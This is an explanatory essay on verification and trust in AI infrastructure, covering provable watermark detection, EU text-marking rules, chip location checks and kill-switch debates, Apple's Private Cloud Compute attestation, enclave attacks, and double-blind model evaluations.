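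*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) keeps the key private but lets others check the detection result. In its example, a company accuses someone of copying its model and has to convince a court that the copy's output carries the company's watermark. The key could leak if the company shows it to the court, but otherwise the court has to take the company's word for the result. With PVMark, the company runs its detector and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the published procedure and got the stated result. The court can check the proof without learning the key.

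To make this practical, Duan and colleagues rebuilt the detector from operations that suit such proofs, mainly hashing, comparing and adding. They also combined the repeated checks on successive words into one. Their system works with three watermarks, including SynthID-Text. They report that it detects the marks as well as the original detectors do, and that checking the proof takes little computation. The proof covers only the detector, which is far simpler than a language model.

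The calculation must be correct, and the company must also have used the right key. In the counting example, an unmarked text would reach 130 matches with about one key in 70,000. A dishonest company could try keys until one made the text appear watermarked, much as a dishonest standards agency could have tried seeds until it found a weak curve. To rule this out, the company could publish a cryptographic commitment to its key before any dispute, and the proof would then have to show that the detector used that key.

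Such proofs suit a court case better than everyday use. The company has to cooperate each time, so an accused student couldn't demand a proof unless the law or a contract allowed it. Choi and colleagues' objection still applies, since an attacker learns as much from a proved yes or no as from an unproved one. But a company that answers only a few formal requests gives attackers little chance to experiment.

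### The European duty to mark text

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. This applies to text, images, audio and video. According to the European Commission, the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible.

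New systems have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older ones ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic's help page lists watermarks for both older and new models, although the mark may be unreliable for some of these models when developers change certain settings.

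The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary and the code adds no obligations beyond the Act's, but the Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Anthropic signed in July and says there are about 190 signatories.

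Companies have applied the duty differently. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, asked why it couldn't mark text only for European users, and a reader replied that a company can't know where its text will end up. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI will instead mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU and let developers who use its API opt in. OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken the mark.

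The law has done less to help people who want to check a text. OpenAI, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and opens its detector to researchers first. Ball objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) that the Act promises people clear information, but companies are meeting that promise with detectors most people can't access. The companies can reply that attackers would use an open detector too. Judging by Milis and colleagues' figures, that is a good reason to withhold word-by-word scores but a much weaker reason to withhold yes-or-no answers.

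Interoperability is a further problem. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared existing methods with the Act's four criteria and found that none met them all. It also noted that researchers had hardly begun to work out what interoperability should mean for text. At present each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't tell whether ChatGPT wrote an essay, and a teacher would have to apply to every company separately. If the companies published half-keys, one program could test for all of their watermarks, but the false positives would add up. Ten tests that each wrongly flagged one honest essay in 1,000 would together flag about one in 100.

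## Tracking AI chips and the dispute over kill switches

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting them through, and American officials want to know where the chips have gone. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Congress is now close to requiring companies to track the chips they export. Chinese officials suspect that someone abroad can already track American chips and switch them off. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, denies this and says that nobody should build such a switch.

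### Measuring distance by signal delay

Suppose a company sells a chip to a data centre in Malaysia and wants to check a year later that it is still there. The company has a server it trusts in Singapore. A delay-based check, also known as ping-based location verification, has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its hardware and sends the signature back.
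3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server works out how far the signal could have travelled in that time.

Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. (Radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, so a smuggler with a radio link could do better. A cautious checker would read 10 milliseconds as 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.)

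The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, because cables bend, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit, so the test can fail to rule out another country even when the chip is across the street from the server. Using several servers helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays reduce accuracy.

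GPS is much more precise than delay-based checks, but it relies on satellite signals that a transmitter on the ground can imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay-based checks would be difficult to fake and are precise enough to help enforce export controls.

Almost everything about the method can be public, so smugglers may know how it works, where the servers are and what the software does. As Kerckhoffs advised, the main secret is a key, here the private key inside each chip. The random number also has to be unpredictable, or smugglers could have the chip sign it in advance and leave the signature on a computer in Singapore.

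Smugglers could not make a chip in Shenzhen look closer by using a computer in Singapore to relay the server's message. The message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, so the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Any delay the relay added would make the chip look further away.

A stolen key does help, because the computer in Singapore can use a copy of the chip's key to sign the number itself, and the chip will appear to the server to be nearby. The maker can't easily replace a key built into hardware, and it can stop accepting the key only after it learns about the theft.

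The damage from stolen keys depends on how many a thief can get. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If every chip had its own key, those smugglers would have had to extract more than 8,000 keys. But the chips were worth around $37,000 each, so a cheap extraction method would soon pay for itself.

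Smugglers can also keep a chip offline so that it never responds to the check. The company then can't locate the chip, but it knows from the missing response that something may be wrong.

### Four mechanisms that people confuse

People who argue about chip tracking often have different mechanisms in mind.

| Mechanism | What it lets an outsider do | What someone who captured it could do |
|---|---|---|
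| Location check | Find out roughly where a chip is | Map where companies keep their chips |
| Usage reporting | Learn about a chip's work, such as the size of a training run | Spy on the owner's projects |
| Remote disabling (a "kill switch") | Stop or slow a chip | Shut down other people's data centres |
| Undocumented access (a backdoor) | Get into a system without the owner's knowledge | Depends on the backdoor, but the owner may not notice |

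A location check returns only a signature, so it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or let anyone stop the chip. Usage reporting is more intrusive because it can reveal the size and timing of a training run, which can be trade secrets. A location check that the seller didn't disclose would count as a backdoor, even if it revealed only which country the chip was in.

The mechanisms are separate, but a government could combine them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that regulators could use location checks only for information or add geolocking, which stops a chip from working in a forbidden place. They also discuss offline licensing, in which a chip runs only if it holds a valid cryptographic licence. If the licence expired, the chip would stop without anyone sending a command, even if the owner had disconnected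 it from the internet. O'Gara and colleagues would reserve licensing for cases where the risks justify it, but a foreign buyer would probably worry about it as much as about a kill switch.

### China's questions about the H20

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, focused on chip location from the start. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic check-ins with a server among the "chip security mechanisms" that the original bill would have required before export. The bill also allowed other, unspecified mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy purpose the commerce secretary approved, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

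Two months later the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for China to comply with the export rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then questioned Nvidia about the H20 and demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor. It cited unnamed American security experts for the claim that the chips could be tracked and disabled remotely. CPO Magazine found no public evidence for this.

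Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of the three and argued at length that American politicians should not require them. Nvidia's processors run in hospital scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars. Engineers normally protect such systems with several layers of safeguards, so that no single failure brings down the whole system. A kill switch would be a single point of failure, because anyone who gained control of it could bypass the other layers. Reber compared it to the Clipper chip and to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

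This is a strong argument against remote disabling. The more chips one switch controls, the more it is worth stealing, and a hospital whose chips were disabled couldn't wait for Nvidia to investigate. It is a much weaker argument against location checks. A thief who stole the location records would learn where companies keep expensive hardware but couldn't turn any of it off. The checking software might have bugs, like any program that answers messages from a network, but Nvidia already ships plenty of software with that risk. Reber himself distinguished between the two when he wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

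Meanwhile, the US government was using a hidden control of its own. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of chips and servers they thought likely to be diverted to China. The equipment came from companies including Nvidia, AMD and Dell.

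A hidden tracker can catch a smuggler who isn't expecting it and perhaps lead investigators to the buyer. But smugglers can find it, and the Reuters report gave them all a reason to search the boxes. It is also unlikely to be much use once someone throws the packaging away. A delay-based check keeps working after the chips are installed, even if the smuggler knows about it. The secret trackers also hurt the United States diplomatically, because they gave China a real example of covert American tracking to cite alongside an accusation it hadn't proved.

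### Whether tracking is feasible

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as optional software that lets customers see where their processors are, whether they are healthy and whether anyone has tampered with them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and open source, although Nvidia runs it as a managed service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool estimates location partly from communication delays.

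The chip industry opposed making location checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations wanted the technology validated at global scale first. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, which argues that companies can't oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the idea won't work. It also says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100, an older chip, and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

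Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia had privately said chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

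Foster wants the bill to pass, and his word is the only evidence of what the engineers said, but his account fits what Nvidia did next. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies that rent out AI processors, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had already made cloud providers there join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the tool's records are used in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls.

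The industry's objection may still be right in a different sense, because although Nvidia can evidently write software that estimates a chip's location, the software might not catch most smugglers. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors by Nvidia's count, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the new rule will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool also relies on attestation, which Nvidia reportedly supports only on its two newest families of chips. A hundred thousand processors would be a good trial of the technology if Nvidia let outsiders study the results.

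### The Chip Security Act in the defence bill

The Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Beijing objected in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

A senior House Republican released the final text of a defense bill of more than 4,000 pages on 8 December. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). It uses language from other bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill is not yet law, but the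 House could vote on it within days.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the Act would have the Commerce Department insist on either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for advanced chips that go overseas. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March was more detailed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes it at length. Negotiators may have changed it since, as they did one of the companion bills, but under the March version:

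- The Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, as far as practicable with existing techniques.
- The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, such as periodic inspections.
- Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and when they had evidence of tampering. They would first have a reasonable time to check or repair it.
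- The department would study stronger mechanisms for up to two years, and could require them within another two.

The reporting rule addresses smugglers who keep a chip offline. A chip that never responds would eventually become a case for BIS, but so would a broken one.

Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the deadlines are much too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, and the stronger mechanisms might now not arrive until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also points out that a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating chips beforehand, or presumably borrow chips to replace missing ones. The inspectors' method can be public, but the date of a visit should stay secret until they arrive. Even a strict follower of Kerckhoffs could accept this exception to openness, because a date is as easy to change as a key.

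### What CSET found

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison so far of ways to check where chips are. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the findings to Tavenner. They reviewed five kinds of method:

- inspectors visit the site
- the owner posts the chips to an inspector
- the owner shows them on video
- the owner tracks them with inventory software
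- the chip's location is worked out from GPS, its network connections or signal delay

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

This is a problem for a law that would accept "inventory monitoring", because the term could mean an inspector counting chips on site, which would pass CSET's tests, or a company's own inventory software, which would not. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria, which would exclude the software.

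To compare costs, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never did better than delay-based checks. The ranking looks solid, but the simulations don't show whether either method is worth paying for. Feldgoise says that delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

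The benefit of location checks is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models from them. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Feldgoise says the undetected share of the trade might be 50% or 90%. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

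Investigators also have to follow up on what location checks find, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. An agency that can't investigate the tips it already has may not gain much from learning that thousands of chips aren't reporting their location, just as open-source maintainers gained little from learning of thousands of flaws that went unrepaired. Automated checks could still help BIS decide which warehouses to visit first.

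Remote access is a larger gap, and more accurate location checks wouldn't close it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check because they are where they should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The defence bill deals with this separately by having the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. To enforce that, officials would need to know who the customers are and perhaps what they are computing. Better location checks therefore give smugglers more reason to rent chips instead, and officials more reason to ask for usage reporting.

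### What a foreign buyer can check

A location check lets the exporter verify where the buyer keeps a chip, but it does not help a suspicious buyer verify that the chip has no hidden functions.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that location software would be transparent and under the owner's control, would use Nvidia's existing channels for managing chips, and could not access the owner's data or alter the chip's performance. If the software is open, a buyer with good engineers could confirm much of this by reading the code, compiling it and watching what it sends over the network. In 2000, nobody could check the NSA's curve seeds nearly as thoroughly.

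However, the Chinese regulator's accusation was about the chip itself. Open monitoring software doesn't show whether the chip's billions of transistors or its firmware contain a kill switch. A few years of normal operation can't prove that there isn't one either, because a kill switch does nothing until somebody uses it.

Supporters of the Act stress that Nvidia could add location checks to existing chips through a software update. This makes the checks cheaper, but it also shows buyers in Shenzhen or Riyadh that an American law can change what a chip does after the sale. A later update could add something worse. A buyer who refused updates would also miss security fixes.

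The Act gives less legal protection against kill switches than supporters suggest. The CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes, from an earlier version of the bill, only says that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause would stop the Commerce Department from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still add one voluntarily and Congress could still require one in another law.

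Congress may soon consider such a law. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that in the new year he intends to introduce stricter legislation, under which an advanced processor would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. A chip without a licence would presumably be useless. Even if the bill never passes, it gives Chinese officials a reasonable basis for doubting assurances that location checks will never lead to remote disabling.

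An effective ban on kill switches would have to forbid every company from selling chips that can be disabled remotely, and independent engineers would need access to the chip designs to check compliance. Even that might not satisfy Beijing, which would have to trust American inspectors and has a commercial reason to stay suspicious because Huawei makes competing chips. Some researchers propose open-source security processors that rival states could inspect together, though mainly for treaties rather than ordinary sales.

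Most buyers affected by the Act are not in China, and many have more practical worries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules risk "vilifying an entire region" and that honest customers now face another layer of checks. But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval to buy. O'Gara and colleagues expect the same bargain to work more widely, because a government that can see where chips go has less need to block sales to whole countries. Buyers like his customers may accept tracking without being sure what else is in the chips, because they would otherwise be unable to get them.

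## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of what a server runs

A foreign buyer can't easily find out what an American chip might do, but an iPhone checks Apple's AI servers before it sends them anything. Apple introduced these servers, called Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The control limits what Apple itself can do. The server may use a request only to answer it, must then delete it, and must not let anyone at Apple read it.

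Encryption alone can't enforce this, because a language model has to read a request to answer it, whereas a messaging service can pass on texts it can't read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why users of an ordinary cloud service have to take such promises on trust. An update could start logging their data without any outside researcher noticing, and an engineer who repairs a server can often see whatever is on it.

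### How an iPhone checks a server

Apple combines a transparency log with attestation:

1. Apple adds the measurements (hashes) of each new version of the server software to the log.
2. Apple publishes the software itself, so that researchers can hash it and compare the result with the log.
3. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed, and it produces a signed report of the measurements.
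4. The iPhone compares that report with the log. It also checks a certificate that identifies the server as a genuine PCC machine.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Suppose Apple wanted to install a version of the server software that copied everyone's requests. If Apple left that version out of the log, phones would not use the server. If Apple logged it, researchers could eventually find the copying, but they might find it late because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software. Apple couldn't give researchers a cleaner version instead, because it wouldn't match the log entry.

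Apple also has to prevent anyone from singling out a user, because the log would do little to protect a journalist if somebody could steer her requests to the one server they had tampered with. The phone therefore leaves her identity out of the routing information, and an outside company relays the request to hide her internet address. The phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. If there were 10,000 servers and each request went to a group of 20, an attacker who controlled one server could read at most about one request in 500, and couldn't choose whose. These measures also make it hard for Apple to treat testers differently from other users.

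### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes the complete server software as compiled programs, including the low-level firmware that starts the machine, but it publishes source code for only some of the parts that matter most to security. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run a release of the software, modify it and send requests to demonstration models.

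The published source code includes the program on the user's device that enforces the check. Apple writes that program too and could write a version that accepts any server, so the check is independent of Apple only if outsiders examine the device's software as well as the server's.

Apple pays researchers who find ways to break its guarantees:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
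|---|---|
| Running any code, with any privileges, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Reaching users' request data outside the protected system through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reaching such data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

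One researcher has collected $150,000 for finding a flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how he used the research environment to find it. An attacker who could supply the setup instructions could write files with full privileges and redirect some of the server's records, including ones about AI requests, to another machine. In the published source code, a function that should have validated part of those instructions was empty.

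Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) reproduces Apple's entry for the flaw, which lists every release before the fix as affected. The servers were therefore vulnerable even though phones had correctly verified that they ran Apple's published software.

A valid attestation does not prove that a system is safe, as Jin and colleagues warned about their own. But Apple's openness helped here, since an outsider found and reported the flaw. Attackers can use the same research environment, but Apple runs the servers and can fix them all itself.

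### Trust in Apple's hardware

Researchers can download the software but cannot inspect the servers, so they have to trust Apple that the chip signing the reports is genuine and that nobody has added anything to the machine. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while an outside observer watches. Apple does not issue the certificate that iPhones look for until this check is complete.

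The accounting firm EY (2026) examined this process for the year to April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Each server had to pass five checks before it got a certificate. EY did not examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the sites, and it gave no opinion on the AI services themselves. The report is meant for Apple, its business customers and a group of security researchers. According to a notice at the front, other readers "may not rely on the Report", though Apple still posts a new one for the public every quarter.

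If Apple itself decided to cheat, it could presumably certify a machine that only imitated a PCC server, or design a chip that leaked data. The audits and the observer make it much harder for a few employees to do this secretly. But a user who checks a signature still can't rule out cheating by Apple, because Apple makes the hardware that produces the signature, and zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation to replace that hardware.

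### Forged attestations

Most companies that use attestation run it on Intel or AMD processors. In 2025 researchers published three attacks on these processors, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each case the attacker has to physically attach a device to the server, so nobody can do it over the internet. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two worked on an older generation of its server processors, and TEE.fail extended the approach to newer ones.

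In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited physical access to a server using equipment that cost under $1,000, built from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could assemble. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can run unprotected software and still produce a valid report. They also presented an Nvidia chip's attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer could then have received proof that an AI model was running in an enclave when it wasn't. On AMD's recent server processors, they extracted signing keys from software that should have been protected.

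These attacks are very useful to a server's owner, a dishonest technician or a landlord with keys to the building, but of little use to a stranger. Attestation is often supposed to guard against those same people. Intel and AMD design their enclaves for guarded data centres, but many services advertise enclaves as a way for customers to avoid having to trust whoever runs the machine.

Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Both companies had said this before, so neither broke a promise, but customers are left without a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in its current processors.

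France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had warned about this gap four weeks before the companies replied. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), ANSSI complains that cloud providers often present enclaves as being as safe as a customer's own computer, even though the processor makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. ANSSI still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence, for example against other customers on the same machine. But it advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the cloud provider to choose a provider they trust, or buy their own hardware and guard it.

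Chuang and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Users could require evidence that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list of those known to be in one. Either would stop somebody who buys a server, extracts its key at home and poses as a cloud provider, but not a dishonest person inside an approved building.

### The move to Google's data centres

The three attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, and PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple also designed PCC to resist a sophisticated physical attacker, so it uses tamper switches and makes users hard to single out.

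In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres, for its most demanding AI features. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Nvidia's AI processors, Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX, one of the enclave technologies that TEE.fail defeated. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices will trust only versions Apple has approved. Apple has promised to publish all the compiled programs, as before, and to give researchers access to live servers through the bounty programme.

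Apple has added two protections for the hardware. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, much like the list of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues recommend. A key stolen from some other Intel server should therefore be useless. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors, so a thief would have to defeat both.

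This is a sensible response to TEE.fail, but its strength depends on which two vendors are paired. Google owns the buildings and makes the Titan chip. If the pair were Google and Intel, a dishonest Google would already control its own chip and have physical access to Intel's. Apple didn't specify the pairs in its announcement. It promised more detail in an updated security guide later in the year and said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

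MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Apple has also started asking users for consent, through a new message, before an AI feature sends data to Google Cloud. Someone who doesn't trust Google can refuse without understanding attestation.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a rival service for its own phones, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It also uses enclaves, encryption and a public ledger, but outsiders can check much less. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review it, and the firm's consultants spent 100 working days on the project. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, published the results. (This is not the Anderson who proved the theorem about open and closed systems.)

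An iPhone checks a server's attestation itself. A phone that uses Google's service encrypts the request with a fixed public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts the request only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network and checks the attestation. The user therefore has to trust Google that the check took place.

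| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's attestation | The user's device | Google's own systems |
| What the company publishes about the server software | Hashes, compiled programs and some source code | Hashes, and the source code of the connection library |
| Can researchers run the server software? | Yes, on a Mac | No |
| Dedicated bug bounty | Yes | Planned |

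Nobody can find a bug by reading a hash.

Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, because no single insider can subvert the central systems. User data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server. They consider this power unavoidable. A model has to work on unencrypted data, so whoever builds the hardware can always add a way to copy that data. Methods that compute on encrypted data are still many orders of magnitude too slow for AI services.

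That argument is right about hardware, including Apple's, but less convincing about software, because Apple has shown that a phone can do the check itself. If Google were dishonest, it could approve an altered server without the phone noticing. To get an altered server past the phone, Apple would have to list the altered software in a public log or build deceptive hardware.

Google said at launch that later releases would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence and more of the code. It also plans to keep more data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes this memory as giving assistants continuity across devices. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, so an attacker who breaks in finds only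 the data being processed at the time. A lasting store of personal information is a more attractive target, and users would have more reason to check the software that protects it.

### Testing a private model with private questions

Attestation can also help two organisations that don't fully trust each other. A government institute may want to test a company's unreleased model with secret questions, for example about biological weapons. If the institute sends the questions to the company, the company could train the model to do well on them, but if the company hands over the model, it risks losing its most valuable property.

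In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out a solution with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side provided a fake version of its private material, with the same format as the real thing.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the code for the test.
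3. Both sides read the code and the rules for using it, then approved and signed them.
4. Both could check an attestation that the enclave, on a rented Microsoft server with an Nvidia chip, was running what they had approved.
5. The model and the questions went into the enclave in encrypted form, the test ran, and only the researcher received the results.
6. The enclave shut down and erased what was left.

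The approval in step 3 matters because attestation can't show whether the code would, say, print the secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time. A real test would have much more code to read, so the human part would probably take far longer.

The trial used stand-ins for private material. GPT-2, which has been public for years, took the place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset took the place of the institute's data. The researcher could also see the model's design. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but neither would have lost anything if the protection had failed. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had missed its central goal of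 protecting real secrets.

OpenMined reached that goal in August 2026 with Google DeepMind. The evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, using unreleased questions. The setup hid the model's weights from the testers and the questions and answers from Google. Until then, contracts and promises not to keep logs had protected such questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

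However, the enclaves were on Google's own cloud. That is fine for protecting the model from the testers, who had no access to the building. But the questions were supposed to stay hidden from Google, and enclave makers' guarantees don't cover attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, and a small model's test scores would hardly justify the effort. For a test that could block a major model's release, the testers would do better to insist on a data centre that the developer doesn't own.

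## X's published ranking code and zero-knowledge proofs about models

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that decides what its users see, but they can't check what software its servers run. An iPhone, by contrast, can check an Apple server's software before sending it anything. X's code ranks posts for the "For You" feed and hides some that it classifies as spam or abuse, so it controls how many people a post reaches. X is the only major social network to publish parts of its ranking system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

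### What X has published

Twitter released the first version on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, analysed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each post, trained models predict how likely a particular user is to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results:

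score = sum of (multiplier × probability of the action)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Narayanan thought the multipliers were the most important disclosure, because no major platform had published its formula before. Twitter had to publish them separately from the code because it adjusts them often and stores them elsewhere. A reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75 reposts. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this didn't mean the posts reached two to four times as many people. Only Twitter could know the real effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

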